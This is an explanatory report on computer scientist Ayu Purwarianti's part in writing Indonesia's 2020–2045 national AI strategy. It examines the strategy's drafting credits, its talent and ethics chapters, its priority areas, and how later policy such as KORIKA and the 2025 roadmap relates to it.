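# Ayu Purwarianti and Indonesia's National AI Strategy (Stranas KA) 2020–2045

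## How the strategy was drafted and where Purwarianti appears in it

Ayu Purwarianti is an Indonesian computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with text and speech, mostly for the Indonesian language. She has taught informatics at Institut Teknologi Bandung (ITB), a state technical university, since 2001, according to CompassList's *Ayu Purwarianti*. Her ITB staff profile, *Dr. Eng. Ayu Purwarianti, S.T, M.T*, lists her rank as *lektor kepala* (associate professor), a 2007 doctorate from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, and many projects, including parsers for Indonesian sentences, tools for the country's regional languages, hoax detection and, more recently, chatbots for mental health. WAN-IFRA's undated speaker profile, *Ayu Purwarianti*, lists her as co-founder and chief scientist of Prosa.ai, a start-up for language, speech and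 vision software, which she joined in December 2017, according to CompassList. A 2024 profile, BMZ Digital.Global's *The future is thinking along*, identifies her as head of ITB's Artificial Intelligence Center and gives her the title "Prof.", one rank above the one on ITB's own page. In *AI For Humanity*, an August 2025 slide deck, Purwarianti described herself as an ITB lecturer, a researcher at the AI centre and deputy chair of KORIKA, an association that promotes AI research and industrial innovation.

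The Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial (Stranas KA) is Indonesia's national AI strategy for 2020 to 2045, the centenary of the country's independence. Its text is a 2020 book, *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial Indonesia 2020-2045*, from the Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology (BPPT). BPPT was the state body that convened the drafting, and the National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN) later absorbed it. BPPT defines the strategy as a policy direction that ministries, agencies, local governments and others can refer to in their AI work, so it is guidance without the force of a regulation. According to GovInsider's *How Indonesia’s new national strategy aims to accelerate the growth of Southeast*, Hammam Riza, who headed BPPT at the time, later told an interviewer that the team had produced a draft presidential regulation in 2021 and that it still awaited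 the president's signature.

### From a minister's request to a printed book

The research and technology minister, Bambang Brodjonegoro, appears to have ordered the strategy. The clearest evidence is his statement at a forum in Jakarta in November 2019, where he acknowledged that AI did not yet have a place in the national roadmap. "I have asked the ministry to formulate it," he said, according to Tempo's *Govt Eyes Artificial Intelligence Strategy Completion in 2020* (2019). The OECD policy database's entry, *National AI Strategy*, is consistent with this and lists the Ministry of Research and Technology as the responsible body.

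Asia Society instead traces the strategy to President Joko Widodo's remark that whichever country controls AI can potentially control the world. The president may well have encouraged interest in AI, but Asia Society's source for the remark is a news article from November 2021, more than a year after the launch, which is weak evidence of what started the work in 2019. Tempo's *BPPT to Complete National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) credits the initiative to several ministries, academics and education organisations. This is compatible with the minister's version if he gave the order and the others joined in.

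By February 2020 BPPT was working on the strategy. Michael Andreas Purwoadi, its director of information and communication technology, told a workshop that the agency would try to finish in July. In March BPPT had a four-part plan. InfoKomputer's *Strategi Pemerintah Kembangkan Teknologi Artificial Intelligence* listed the parts as regulation and ethics, skills and education, infrastructure and data, and governance. The book kept the first three but replaced governance, by which BPPT meant leadership, management and direction, with research and industrial innovation. A section of the last chapter covers who should run the programme. Skills and education, the theme closest to Purwarianti's later part in the book, was already on BPPT's list in March, though it is unclear who put it there.

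BPPT formed working groups of experts from government, universities, industry and communities. Indonesian officials call this combination the "quadruple helix", a term from innovation policy. BPPT says the strategy sets out what the groups arrived at in discussion. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, later praised the method in his ministry's *Kecerdasan Artifisial Bantu Ungkit Perekonomian Nasional di Masa Depan*.

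Brodjonegoro and Hammam Riza each signed a foreword to the strategy in July 2020. MFAT's *Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by New Zealand's foreign ministry, and InfoKomputer's *AIIS 2021 Wujudkan Kolaborasi Riset dan Inovasi KA Indonesia 2045* (2021) both date the launch to 10 August 2020. The book was first printed in December 2020. Brodjonegoro wrote in his foreword that the public would still have a chance to comment, so the December text may differ from what BPPT presented in August. The credits discussed below are from the December book.

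To choose its themes, BPPT drew up a table of Indonesia's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in AI, using a framework from the World Economic Forum. For strengths and weaknesses it looked at the workforce, digital infrastructure, cooperation between industry and universities, training capacity and regulation. For opportunities and threats it looked at the innovation ecosystem, adoption by industry and by the public sector, and international cooperation. From this it derived two sets of themes:

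- **Four focus areas**, which cut across all sectors: ethics and policy; talent development; infrastructure and data; research and industrial innovation.
- **Five priority areas**, where Indonesia should apply AI first: health services; bureaucratic reform; education and research; food security; mobility and smart cities.

The book has eight chapters. After an introduction and a chapter on vision and mission, chapters 3 to 6 each cover one focus area. Chapter 7 covers the five priority areas, and chapter 8 covers the quick projects, the roadmap to 2045 and the proposals for institutions.

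### The credits

BPPT lists four pages of names under the title *Tim Penyusun* (drafting team). There is no separate steering committee. Brodjonegoro and Hammam Riza, who steered the work, signed the forewords and head a list of 19 reviewers. Most of the other reviewers come from ministries, state agencies and universities, with a few from companies and AI associations. The reviewers are followed by nine editors, under Hary Budiarto, and a secretariat of 12.

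Between the editors and the secretariat comes the *Tim Penulis*, the writing team. It consists of five working groups with 80 places in all.

| Working group | Chair | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Talent development | Mirna Adriani, Universitas Indonesia | 18 |
| Ethics and policy study | Ismunandar, Ministry of Research and Technology/BRIN | 19 |
| Infrastructure and data | Michael Purwoadi, BPPT | 16 |
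| Research and industrial innovation | Indra Utoyo, Bank Rakyat Indonesia | 14 |
| Priorities and quick wins | Yono Reksoprodjo, Indonesia Defence University | 13 |

Purwarianti is listed second in Mirna Adriani's group, with ITB as her affiliation. Prosa.ai does not appear beside anyone's name, so she seems to have taken part as an academic rather than for the company.

Identifying Adriani's group as the talent group requires a small inference. In text copied from the digital file, the talent and ethics headings appear one after the other, followed by the two lists of names, so the copied text alone does not show which list belongs to which heading.

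The next page of credits mostly resolves which list belongs to which heading. It also has two headings followed by two lists, with infrastructure and data as the first heading and research and industrial innovation as the second. The first list has BPPT's technology director as chair and includes two officials of the national statistics agency. The second has a banker as chair and includes people from the online marketplaces Tokopedia and Bukalapak. The lists are plainly in the same order as the headings. If the page with Purwarianti's name follows the same pattern, her list, which comes first, is the one for talent.

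The membership of the groups also supports this identification. The list under Ismunandar has two people with law degrees, an official of the communications ministry and two officers of the national cybersecurity agency, as one would expect of a group on ethics and policy. Adriani's list has nobody with a law degree and nobody from the cybersecurity agency, and eight of its 18 members are listed with a university. Some affiliations don't distinguish the groups, since the financial regulator and the start-ups Kata.ai, Nodeflux and Bukalapak have people on both lists. Together, the order of the lists and the membership of the groups make the identification almost certain, though all the evidence for it comes from one book.

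### What the listing proves

The credits show that BPPT counted Purwarianti among the strategy's writers. This makes the case for calling her an author stronger than it is for some others. GovInsider, for example, describes Hammam Riza as one of the drafters, but the credits list him as a reviewer and not as a member of any writing group.

The listing does not prove that she wrote any particular sentence, since BPPT gives no bylines for the chapters. The link between the talent group and chapter 4, on talent development, rests on their matching titles, which are good evidence of the group's involvement but not of any individual member's. The credits also don't record how many meetings she attended, what she argued for or whether she agreed with everything in the final strategy. Her second place on the list means little by itself. The lists are not alphabetical, so someone may have put her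 there for a reason, but chair is the only position BPPT marks in any group.

The editing is another reason for caution. Eight of the nine editors also sat in the working groups, where all eight are listed as BPPT staff. Every group had at least one of them. The editor in Purwarianti's group was Sri Saraswati Wisjnu Wardhani, third on the list. Whatever the academics and company people contributed, BPPT staff had charge of the final wording, and a panel headed by the minister reviewed it.

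In the table of strengths and weaknesses, BPPT counts Indonesian and the regional languages as a national asset for training language-based AI, and lists the shortage of open collections of Indonesian text and speech as a weakness. This is Purwarianti's own subject, and she may have raised the point, but nothing in the book ties it to her. The table is in the introduction, which belongs to no single group, and other participants also knew the problem. Kata.ai, which makes conversational software in Indonesian, had people in four of the five groups. The ethics group included Moch. Arief Bijaksana, representing what the credits abbreviate as IACL, evidently the Indonesian computational linguistics association that Purwarianti once chaired.

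The credits do not list Purwarianti as a chair, reviewer or editor, or as a member of the groups for ethics, infrastructure, research, or priorities and quick wins. They also name others from ITB. Dwi Hendratmo Widyantoro was in the talent group with her, Bambang Riyanto Trilaksono was in the research group, and Suhono Harso Supangkat, whose listing also gives the smart-city association APIC, was in the priorities group. Reini Wirahadikusumah was a reviewer. The evidence supports calling Purwarianti "one of the authors", but not "the author" or "the architect".

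### KORIKA came later

Azhar wrongly attributes the strategy to KORIKA in *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*, a later press article on the government's 2025 roadmap. KORIKA came after the strategy, having begun as a proposal in it.

In the book it is still called "KORI-KA", short for *Kolaborasi Riset dan Inovasi Industri Kecerdasan Artifisial* (Collaboration on AI Research and Industrial Innovation). BPPT wanted an "orchestrator" to bring the four sectors together and make sure the research and innovation programmes ran well. It was to be light and independent, and to rely as little as possible on the state budget. It might have a fixed initial term (BPPT suggested three years), and could even be a programme instead of an organisation.

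The association, KORIKA, existed by November 2021, and InfoKomputer named Brodjonegoro as its founder in a report that month. Hammam Riza, now its chair, called it a mandate of the strategy launched in 2020, and he repeated this in an interview with GovInsider.

The mistake probably comes from the overlap in people. WAN-IFRA's *Prof. Dr. Hammam Riza* records that Hammam headed BPPT from 2019 to 2021 and then chaired KORIKA. VOI's *CORIKA Targets Revision Of Artificial Intelligence Stranas Can Be Completed Before* quotes him, as KORIKA's chair, saying of the 2020 work that "we have developed an artificial intelligence national strategy". A reporter could easily take "we" to mean KORIKA.

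Purwarianti was KORIKA's deputy chair by August 2025, five years after the strategy's launch. This position is not evidence that she played a leading part in the drafting, because KORIKA did not write the strategy. BPPT had proposed KORIKA under research and industrial innovation, a focus area whose working group did not include her.

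## What the talent chapter proposed and what followed

Chapter 4 of the strategy is eleven pages long and covers talent development, the subject of Purwarianti's working group. BPPT listed the problems the chapter addresses in the introduction, in a table of strengths and weaknesses. It wrote that Indonesia had few AI experts, lecturers and professors, and that graduates in mathematics, science, engineering and computer science were poorly prepared for AI jobs. Most universities lacked competent teachers, laboratories, datasets or a syllabus for AI, and schools did not teach it at all. BPPT also listed as a threat that skilled people preferred jobs abroad or with foreign companies, which paid more.

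BPPT did not quantify any of these problems. The table includes no count of AI lecturers in 2020 and no estimate of how many the country needed, so it cannot serve as a baseline for judging later progress.

### Getting people into AI work

BPPT expected three kinds of company to need AI staff: those that use AI in their business, build AI products or develop new AI technology. People could qualify through formal education, from primary school to a doctorate, or through non-formal courses at public and private training institutions. BPPT sorted these workers into basic, intermediate and advanced levels. It also wanted to train researchers to create new products and entrepreneurs to create new industries.

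The chapter's first programme is meant to bring teaching closer to what employers want, which Indonesian officials call "link and match". The main tool is certification:

1. Ministries study what industry needs and how many workers, researchers and entrepreneurs the country has.
2. The communications ministry and the certification bodies draw up a map of AI occupations, which they fit to Indonesia's national qualifications framework and its nine levels.
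3. The same bodies write competency standards, known as SKKNI, that define the knowledge, skills and attitudes each job requires. Schools and training institutions can then design courses around them.
4. Bodies licensed by the national professional certification agency, BNSP, or working under the national accreditation committee, test people and certify them. Certificates need periodic renewal.

This is a sensible way to help an employer who can't judge an applicant's AI skills. It suits jobs with settled tasks, such as preparing data, better than research, where the required skills change quickly. Renewal helps with that only if someone also keeps the standards up to date.

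The second programme, talent management, centres on a national database of AI workers, researchers and entrepreneurs (the "talent pool"). It also includes a plan for scholarships and an increase in the number of certified people. For schools, BPPT proposed more teaching of computational thinking, the skill of breaking a problem into steps a computer could carry out. In the introduction, BPPT had promised something broader, AI education in all institutions, beginning in primary and secondary school.

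Some schoolteachers have since received training. In *Preparing Indonesia Talent for Indonesia Future*, an undated slide deck, Susanti counts 960 teachers and 29 tutors in coding and AI training at Artificial Intelligence Center Indonesia. The teachers came from eight cities and districts, a small start for a country of Indonesia's size. The figures do not show a link between the training and the strategy.

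BPPT also wanted AI talent to have good character. It proposed making nationalism part of the certification scheme, with the agency that promotes Pancasila, the state's five founding principles, leading the effort. BPPT did not explain how examiners would test engineers for nationalism.

The third programme would supply teaching materials, training data, computing equipment and case studies guided by companies. The fourth would encourage research and new businesses through incentives for researchers and for companies that work with universities, and through a consortium of government, business, universities and communities.

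To start these last two programmes, government and industry would first set up a joint enterprise for market research, product research and product development. Universities would gradually take over that work, leaving the enterprise with only a management role. A diagram shows a staff of 100, chosen through a national selection, and Indonesian directors with experience in multinational companies. The staff figure is the closest the chapter comes to a headcount target, but it covers one organisation, not the country's needs.

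KORIKA's name and design came from the research chapter, but in chapter 8 BPPT cites the needs of the talent, research and data areas together as grounds for a coordinating organisation. Through its proposal, Purwarianti's group therefore helped make the case for such a body, though this does not show what she thought of it.

The chapter offers least on the loss of skilled people to better-paid jobs. BPPT proposed designing an incentive scheme for AI researchers and teachers, without suggesting an amount, and including Indonesians abroad in its studies of talent supply. Better salaries in Indonesia, the direct remedy, appear only in the introduction, where BPPT listed them under ethics and policy.

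### Targets and dates

BPPT turned the four programmes into 19 items for 2020–2024 and six for 2025–2045. The first roadmap table runs year by year and the second in five-year steps.

| Programme | Items, 2020–2024 | Items, 2025–2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification scheme | 6 | 0 |
| Talent management | 5 | 5 |
| Learning ecosystem | 5 | 1 |
| Innovation ecosystem | 3 | 0 |

BPPT's six items for the two decades after 2025 all repeat part of its plan for the first five years: the talent database, the talent management plan, computational thinking and character education in schools, national character, more certified people, and a system for sharing knowledge about AI.

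None of the 25 items has a numerical target. Some are still easy to check, such as whether a ministry has published a competency standard. "Increase the number of certified people" is countable, but it has no starting figure or goal, so one more certificate would satisfy it. There is no unit for measuring national character.

BPPT set six aims for talent but no indicators, which falls short of its own standard. In the strategy's introduction, it criticised other countries' strategies for vague goals that make success hard to measure, and promised measurable ones for Indonesia. It did set figures for research and industrial innovation, including a 10.5 per cent contribution by AI to economic output by 2030.

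The strategy also assigns responsibility loosely. Chapter 4 names a ministry or agency for nearly every item, but usually only as one that "can" do the work. The chapter and the roadmap disagree on who should study industry's needs. The chapter assigns this to the Ministry of Industry, while the roadmap omits that ministry and assigns it to the education and research ministries, universities and industry associations.

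### The two quick projects

Chapter 8 lists quick projects, each meant to take no more than a year, cost little and build confidence in the strategy. The talent project was a map of supply and demand.

BPPT placed a second project, the *Pusat Sarana Pelatihan Kecerdasan Artifisial* (AI training facilities centre), under infrastructure and data, which was another working group's field, though its name makes it easy to mistake for part of the talent programme. It was to be an online platform with training data, open algorithms, information on competency standards and access to powerful computers at universities and research institutes. People could have learned on it, but "training" here also refers to training AI models. The ministry for tourism and the creative economy was to lead the project, with industry sponsors and universities contributing computing power.

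### Following the talent map to 2026

BPPT described the supply and demand map in detail and wanted it quickly, so the map is a good test of what became of the chapter. The manpower ministry would map workers, the research ministry would map researchers, and the tourism and creative economy ministry would map entrepreneurs. A fourth ministry, Education and Culture, would be responsible for the related database in chapter 4.

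BPPT planned to collect the information in two ways. In "passive" mapping, people would enter their details in a government application distributed through universities and employers, and officials would then classify them. In "active" mapping, people would take an assessment based on criteria set by AI companies, and the companies would use the results to recruit. Active mapping would yield more useful information because it would show how many people applied, how many were good enough and which skills companies were hiring for.

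The idea had official support in 2020. Nizam, the education ministry's director general of higher education and one of the strategy's reviewers, told a Huawei online forum that the aims included a talent pool suited to industry's needs, according to InfoKomputer's *Strategi Indonesia Kembangkan AI, Fokus Garap Dua Ekosistem Ini* (2020). BPPT wanted his ministry to build the database.

BPPT also asked the government to make AI an integral part of its Grand Design for National Talent Management, a plan for finding and developing talented people in general. Presiden Republik Indonesia's *Perpres No. 108 Tahun 2024* (2024), a presidential regulation, gives that plan a legal basis and provides for an integrated database of talented people and the support they receive, from "pre-seeding" to the strengthening of outstanding talent. Bappenas' *Rencana Aksi Desain Besar Manajemen Talenta Nasional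 Tahun 2025-2029* (2026), a regulation from the national planning agency, adds an action plan.

Talent management was already in the government's 2020–2024 development plan when BPPT wrote the strategy, and BPPT was trying to attach AI to it, so the database should not be counted as a success for the strategy. It also differs from the map BPPT wanted. Bappenas defines talent as individuals with the best abilities in their fields, whereas BPPT meant to include basic-level workers. The database records people and the support they receive, which covers supply, but BPPT also wanted information on employers' demand.

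By 2026 another ministry was working on the same question. *Kajian Strategi Pengembangan Talenta AI di Indonesia* (Pahlevi, Nugroho et al., 2026), a study for the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi, formerly Kominfo), has a chapter on the supply of AI talent, the demand for it and levels of competence. The chapter ends with a proposed set of levels for Indonesia. It is unclear whether the ministries ever finished the 2020 quick project, but if they did, the map evidently did not settle the question.

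### Komdigi's study and the AI Talent Factory

Pahlevi and colleagues list six obstacles to developing AI talent:

- a gap between what AI courses teach and what industry needs;
- too few qualified teachers;
- limited digital and computing infrastructure;
- weak basic skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics;
- poor access to retraining;
- low spending on research and development.

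BPPT had named at least four of these problems in 2020: the gap with industry, the teachers, the infrastructure and the low spending on research. The repetition suggests they have lasted, but it doesn't show whether they have grown or shrunk. The 2026 list comes from earlier publications, one of them from 2020, not a new survey.

The two documents differ more in their remedies. Pahlevi and colleagues recommend incentives to keep talented people, a problem that chapter 4 hardly addressed. They also include a scheme for evaluating training by its resources, activities, outputs and eventual effects, which the 2020 roadmap lacked. Both documents cite Singapore's AI apprenticeship programme as an example, which BPPT described as a structured nine-month course.

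Komdigi already runs its own training programme, the AI Talent Factory, through its Digital Talent Development Centre. The centre's head, Said Mirza Pahlevi, is the first author of the study, so the study is better evidence of what the ministry plans than of how well its training works. Azhar reports in *Indonesia aims to build AI sovereignty through the AI Talent Factory* that Pahlevi sees the programme as a way to strengthen national self-reliance in AI by working closely with universities.

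One of those universities is Universitas Gadjah Mada (UGM). UGM's *Indonesia Launches AI Talent Factory Workshop to Build the Next Generation* (2026), on an April workshop, reports the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, as saying that the country needs people who can develop technology as well as use it. Another partner is Brawijaya University in Malang. ANTARA's *Indonesia scales AI Talent Factory to boost government programs* quotes Patria as saying that trainees will work on problems in government programmes covering areas such as child stunting, free school meals, business models for cooperatives, and health care.

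This resembles parts of chapter 4, where BPPT wanted universities, government and industry to train people together using real cases, but the division of labour has changed. In 2020 BPPT made the communications ministry responsible for the occupational map, the competency standards and part of the supply of computers for teaching. The ministry now trains people itself and has them work on the government's problems, whereas BPPT had put industry's needs first.

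### Whether the later work comes from the strategy

The similarity does not show that Komdigi based its university training programme on chapter 4. Governments in many countries want more AI engineers, and Komdigi could have come up with the programme independently.

In two forewords and a background section, Pahlevi and colleagues explain the purpose of their study with reference to digital sovereignty, competitiveness and the government's vision for 2045, but do not mention the strategy. Patria likewise linked AI talent to the 2045 vision at a summit in Jakarta, as ANTARA (2026) reported. The strategy is also based on that vision, so the study and the strategy may share the date only because they have a common source. They may be indirectly connected through the 2025 national AI roadmap, which also came from Komdigi and which Azhar describes as building on the strategy.

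The clearest reference to the strategy comes from outside the government, in a National University of Singapore report (NUS, 2026) on a roundtable about AI talent and the future of work, held in Jakarta in May 2025. The report's introduction names the strategy as part of the background to Indonesia's AI policy but does not call the roundtable a result of it. Participants wanted targeted investment, cooperation between the public and private sectors, and incentives for sharing knowledge and taking responsible risks. Chapter 4's fourth programme had also included incentives five years earlier.

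### Indonesian language data

NUS also reports the view that Indonesia should adapt AI tools and retrain models with its own data and languages. BPPT's table of weaknesses already included the shortage of open collections of Indonesian text and speech, which are Purwarianti's field.

The fuller explanation is in chapter 5, on infrastructure and data. An AI system that learns from labelled examples needs people to prepare them, for instance by marking each word in a recording of speech. BPPT's rule of thumb was a thousand examples per category, which for speech meant a thousand recordings of every word, in different accents and pronunciations. Much of the labelling was manual and therefore expensive, and BPPT warned that too little data would make systems inaccurate or biased. It proposed public datasets, including collections of Indonesian, and shared cloud computing. The rule of thumb is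 dated, since today's language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, but they too need large amounts of Indonesian to learn the language well.

Purwarianti was not in the infrastructure and data group, which corresponds to Chapter 5, so the overlap with her research does not show that she wrote the passage. Chapter 4 has an item on training data, under which the education ministry would provide material from various media for students to practise with, but it does not mention language.

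## The ethics chapter and the five priority areas, written by other groups

The titles of chapter 3, on ethics and policy, and chapter 7, on the five priority areas, match those of working groups that did not include Purwarianti, so those groups probably wrote the chapters.

### Pancasila and trustworthy AI

BPPT presents its AI policy as a way to put Pancasila into practice. It describes Pancasila as an order based on faith, humanity, nationhood, the people and their welfare, with a "familial" outlook that puts the many first but still respects each person's dignity. It quotes the preamble to the 1945 constitution, which commits the state to protecting the nation, promoting general welfare and educating the people. It also adds ten principles from a 2019 law on science and technology, among them faith in God, scientific truth, respect for traditional knowledge and the sovereignty of the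 state.

None of this would tell an engineer much. BPPT does not work out what putting the many first would mean for, say, a loan-scoring system that is accurate on average but wrong about a small ethnic group. More practical guidance comes in six conditions for AI that the public can trust:

- people supervise the system;
- it is robust and secure, with a backup plan if something goes wrong;
- it protects privacy and the quality of data;
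- people can understand and trace its decisions;
- it serves social and environmental well-being;
- it is inclusive, fair and free of discrimination.

The chapter gives no source for this list. Its headings closely match the guidelines for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group published in 2019, except for accountability, which BPPT covers separately. The G20 group of large economies also adopted AI principles in 2019, but BPPT does not cite them in the chapter. Borrowing from Europe is not a fault in itself, and foreign companies can follow familiar rules more easily. But it means the chapter uses Pancasila as a statement of purpose and takes its detailed conditions from elsewhere.

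On supervision, BPPT distinguishes three arrangements, and keeps their English names:

- **Human-in-the-loop**: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human-on-the-loop**: a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation.
- **Human-in-command**: a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it.

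A doctor who approves each diagnosis is in the loop, while an engineer who watches a city's traffic lights is on the loop. BPPT does not say which arrangement each kind of system needs, so a company could choose the least demanding one and still claim human oversight.

BPPT is clearer about legal responsibility: it holds that AI cannot be a legal subject with rights and duties, because it is a product of human technology. It sorts possible rules into four kinds: rules for particular technologies, such as facial recognition and automated decisions; rules for particular sectors, such as finance and health; criminal and civil liability for unintended harm; and codes of ethics that take account of industry proposals.

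### What would bind anyone

Nothing in chapter 3 binds a company or a ministry, apart from laws already in force. BPPT acknowledged this by proposing that the president turn the strategy into a regulation, which would commit every party to its targets. It expected the regulation to take more than a year. The chapter's other programmes also depend on later action by government or parliament, except for one under which officials would enforce an existing rule.

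| Proposal in chapter 3 | Status in 2020 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the 2016 regulation on information security | Binding, but poorly implemented | Unclear |
| Technology audits by BPPT, including of AI | Plan | BRIN absorbed BPPT |
| Personal data protection law | Bill | Law No. 27 of 2022 |
| Presidential regulation adopting the strategy | Plan | Drafted in 2021; no sign of a signature |
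| Ethics commission | Provided for in the 2019 science law | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity law | Bill | Still unfinished in November 2026 |
| Organisation to coordinate AI development | Plan | KORIKA, founded in August 2021 |

The ethics commission (*Komisi Etik*) was to steer national AI policy and ensure that development followed the strategy. Its members would come from several disciplines. They would review whether projects were ethically acceptable, supervise compliance with a code of ethics, and investigate and punish violations. But the commission in the 2019 law is ad hoc, and BPPT did not explain how a temporary body would supervise AI for 25 years.

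*Care needed in new national AI strategy* (Iswara, 2020), a Jakarta Post article published three days after the launch, reported that the strategy suggested a data ethics board to oversee AI development, along with regulations and national standards. The board may be the ethics commission under another name or a separate proposal. BPPT may also have changed the plan between the August e-book and the December printing. Among chapter 3's programmes, the closest to a standard is a proposed regulation on technology audits, which BPPT would have carried out until the government created a specialised agency.

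The book covers data sovereignty mainly under the mission for infrastructure and data, where BPPT defines it as having available training data, a system for connecting data, and shared computing infrastructure. One goal is open exchange of data from public services, with attention to security and personal confidentiality. Another is for the state to be able to access all the data it needs for its strategic interests. BPPT does not reconcile that goal with the privacy condition in chapter 3, or say who would decide which interests are strategic. A data protection law could limit that access, so the bill is one of the more important items in the ethics chapter.

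### The five priority areas

Chapter 7 covers the use of AI on public problems. The clearest outside account of the chapter is *Priorities and Challenges of Indonesia’s Artificial Intelligence National Strategy (Stranas KA)*, an article by the University of Indonesia researcher Unggul Sagena on the site of SAFEnet, a digital-rights group. The article mixes the strategy's proposals with other government programmes, and its few numerical targets come from those programmes.

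**Health services.** The problem is providing care of a consistent standard to 278 million people on some 6,000 inhabited islands. BPPT illustrates this by comparing hospital beds in Indonesia and five other Southeast Asian countries, and by mapping how unevenly the beds are distributed. SAFEnet adds that the pandemic sped up plans for smart hospitals and contact tracing. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, later gave early detection of disease as an example of AI in health care, according to VIVA's *Minister*. Early detection could help where specialists are scarce, but it would not relieve the shortage of beds.

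**Bureaucratic reform.** Government services are slow, and the delays make business expensive. According to SAFEnet, early in the pandemic the government had spent less than 5 per cent of the 87.6 trillion rupiah (about $6 billion) set aside for health because of delays in verification and approval. BPPT tied this area to an existing presidential regulation on electronic government. President Joko Widodo proposed the most concrete use of AI in November 2019, when he said the government wanted to replace some civil service positions with it, as Iswara reported. Iswara's report includes no figure from him for how many.

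In **education and research**, the strategy aims for teaching that adapts to the student. SAFEnet lists educational games, software that sorts students by ability or need, and tests that get harder or easier depending on the student's answers. For researchers, the strategy suggests work on AI chips and new deep-learning models, and on problems drawn from Indonesia's many languages and cultures. SAFEnet also repeats a government estimate that Indonesia would need nearly 130 million digital workers by 2020, which is not credible because it is close to the country's entire workforce.

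**Food security.** Poverty and food shortages vary greatly between provinces, and BPPT maps both poverty rates and the share of spending that goes on food. According to SAFEnet, the strategy would use AI to find the places most in need from satellite images, and would build a national food database to predict supply and plan distribution. This area comes closest to having a target. In its research mission, BPPT hoped that Indonesia would be among the world's top five in AI for the "agro-maritime" sector, meaning farming and the sea. It did not say how anyone would calculate the ranking, and a high ranking would not necessarily mean that fewer people went hungry.

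**Mobility and smart cities.** Almost 60 per cent of Indonesians live in urban areas. SAFEnet links AI to traffic control and to electronic logbooks that record drivers' working and resting hours. It also cites a government plan for "100 smart cities", which it says covers 98 cities and 416 districts. The total of 514 matches SAFEnet's figure for the whole national fibre-optic network, so the plan evidently covers the entire country. The communications ministry began the plan in 2017, before the strategy, so its target is not an achievement of the strategy.

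BPPT's roadmap for the five priority areas covers only 2020–2024, while the roadmap for the focus areas runs to 2045. The government has nevertheless kept the five areas, and VIVA reports that Meutya Hafid still names them as the priorities of the national AI strategy.

### What the critics wanted

Iswara quoted three experts in August 2020. They welcomed the strategy, or at least the idea of having one, but wanted more from it.

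Alia Yofira Karunian, a researcher at the human-rights group ELSAM, made the most serious criticism. She wanted a strategy centred on human needs and based on fairness, accountability and transparency. Her example was COMPAS, software used in the United States to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had found racial bias in it. She also called for protection of personal data and a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

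BPPT addresses much of this in the December book. Its six conditions include transparency, privacy and fairness, a separate passage covers accountability, and the government was to get the data protection bill passed. But the treatment of fairness is weaker than the heading suggests, because BPPT explains the condition mainly as designing AI so that everyone can use it. COMPAS harmed defendants whom it scored, and they were not its users, so better access to the software would not have helped them.

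BPPT listed automated decision-making only as something the state might regulate. It did not propose a right to refuse an automated decision either. Article 10 of the 2022 data protection law later came closer to what Karunian wanted. It lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or other significant effects on them.

Rudi Rusdiah, who chaired an association for big data and AI, wanted the government to give priority to trade and industry. None of the five priority areas covers either. The research chapter partly makes up for this with plans for finance and supply chains, and BPPT set a target for AI's contribution to economic output that rises to 22.5 per cent in 2045. Rusdiah's priorities might have brought quicker returns, since Indonesian companies already had the highest rate of AI adoption in Southeast Asia, according to a 2018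 survey by the research firm IDC. BPPT chose areas where the public would notice the benefit, which is reasonable for a state-led strategy.

He also said that AI should assist people at work, not replace them. BPPT's conditions require people to supervise AI but do not protect anyone's job. The president's idea of replacing civil servants conflicts with this view. Rusdiah also wanted rules against algorithmic errors that harm people. Chapter 3 has a condition on technical safety and a category for liability, but no rule that a victim could use.

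Wisnu Jatmiko, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Indonesia, was more concerned with the basics: internet connections, skilled people and infrastructure. He also recommended a national cloud computing system to prevent leaks of confidential information. BPPT had identified these basic problems and proposed shared computing, but mainly to give developers capacity and data. To prevent leaks, it relied on better enforcement of the 2016 security regulation.

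SAFEnet's article is milder than one might expect from a digital-rights group. It lists network infrastructure, digital skills and a shared understanding of AI across sectors as challenges. BPPT gave the first two their own chapters and left the third largely to the coordinating organisation that became KORIKA. SAFEnet does not discuss how contact tracing affects privacy or what happens to a pupil whom software misclassifies, although chapter 3 was meant for such cases.

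### From the strategy to the 2025 white paper

Most of the ethics chapter depended on the presidential regulation, which officials and observers repeatedly expected soon. SAFEnet, citing sources as late as March 2022, called it "very-soon-to-be". In 2022 BRIN set up a research centre for AI and cybersecurity, partly to draft new rules. MFAT thought in July 2023 that a presidential regulation might come as early as the end of that year, with implementing rules in force by the end of 2025.

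In December 2023, the communications ministry issued a non-binding circular on AI ethics. It gave companies a set of values to refer to, much as chapter 3 had done three years earlier, but without the commission that was supposed to enforce them.

In 2025 the ministry, now called Komdigi, started again with a task force for a national AI roadmap. A civil-society position paper by EngageMedia (2025) describes seven working groups and an approach inspired by a 2024 UNESCO assessment of Indonesia's readiness for AI. Ethics and policy, which had shared one group in 2020, now had separate groups. EngageMedia wanted AI governance, including the roadmap, to be based on human rights, a position close to Karunian's five years earlier.

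Azhar reports that the task force had 443 members from government, universities, industry, civil society and the media. BPPT's working groups had 80 places. It is unclear whether Purwarianti was a member of the task force. Membership would be unsurprising given her post at KORIKA that August, but the post is not evidence of it. The roadmap's talent group is also different from the one she belonged to in 2020.

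Komdigi published the roadmap as a white paper in early August 2025 and asked the public for comments. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the draft was nearly 200 pages long and came with draft ethical guidelines that included governance structures and safeguards against risk. Iradat Wirid, a researcher at Universitas Gadjah Mada, noted that the government no longer treated AI only as a matter of technology and economics. The white paper made the state budget the main source of funding for national innovation.

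### The draft regulation on AI ethics

A 2025 draft of the ethics regulation kept Pancasila as its main moral foundation. Fitrianggraeni and Putri write that it made ministries and agencies responsible for building social justice and national unity into algorithms, so that AI would not widen economic or gender inequality. The draft says more than chapter 3 about what Pancasila is for, but it doesn't explain how to build national unity into an algorithm.

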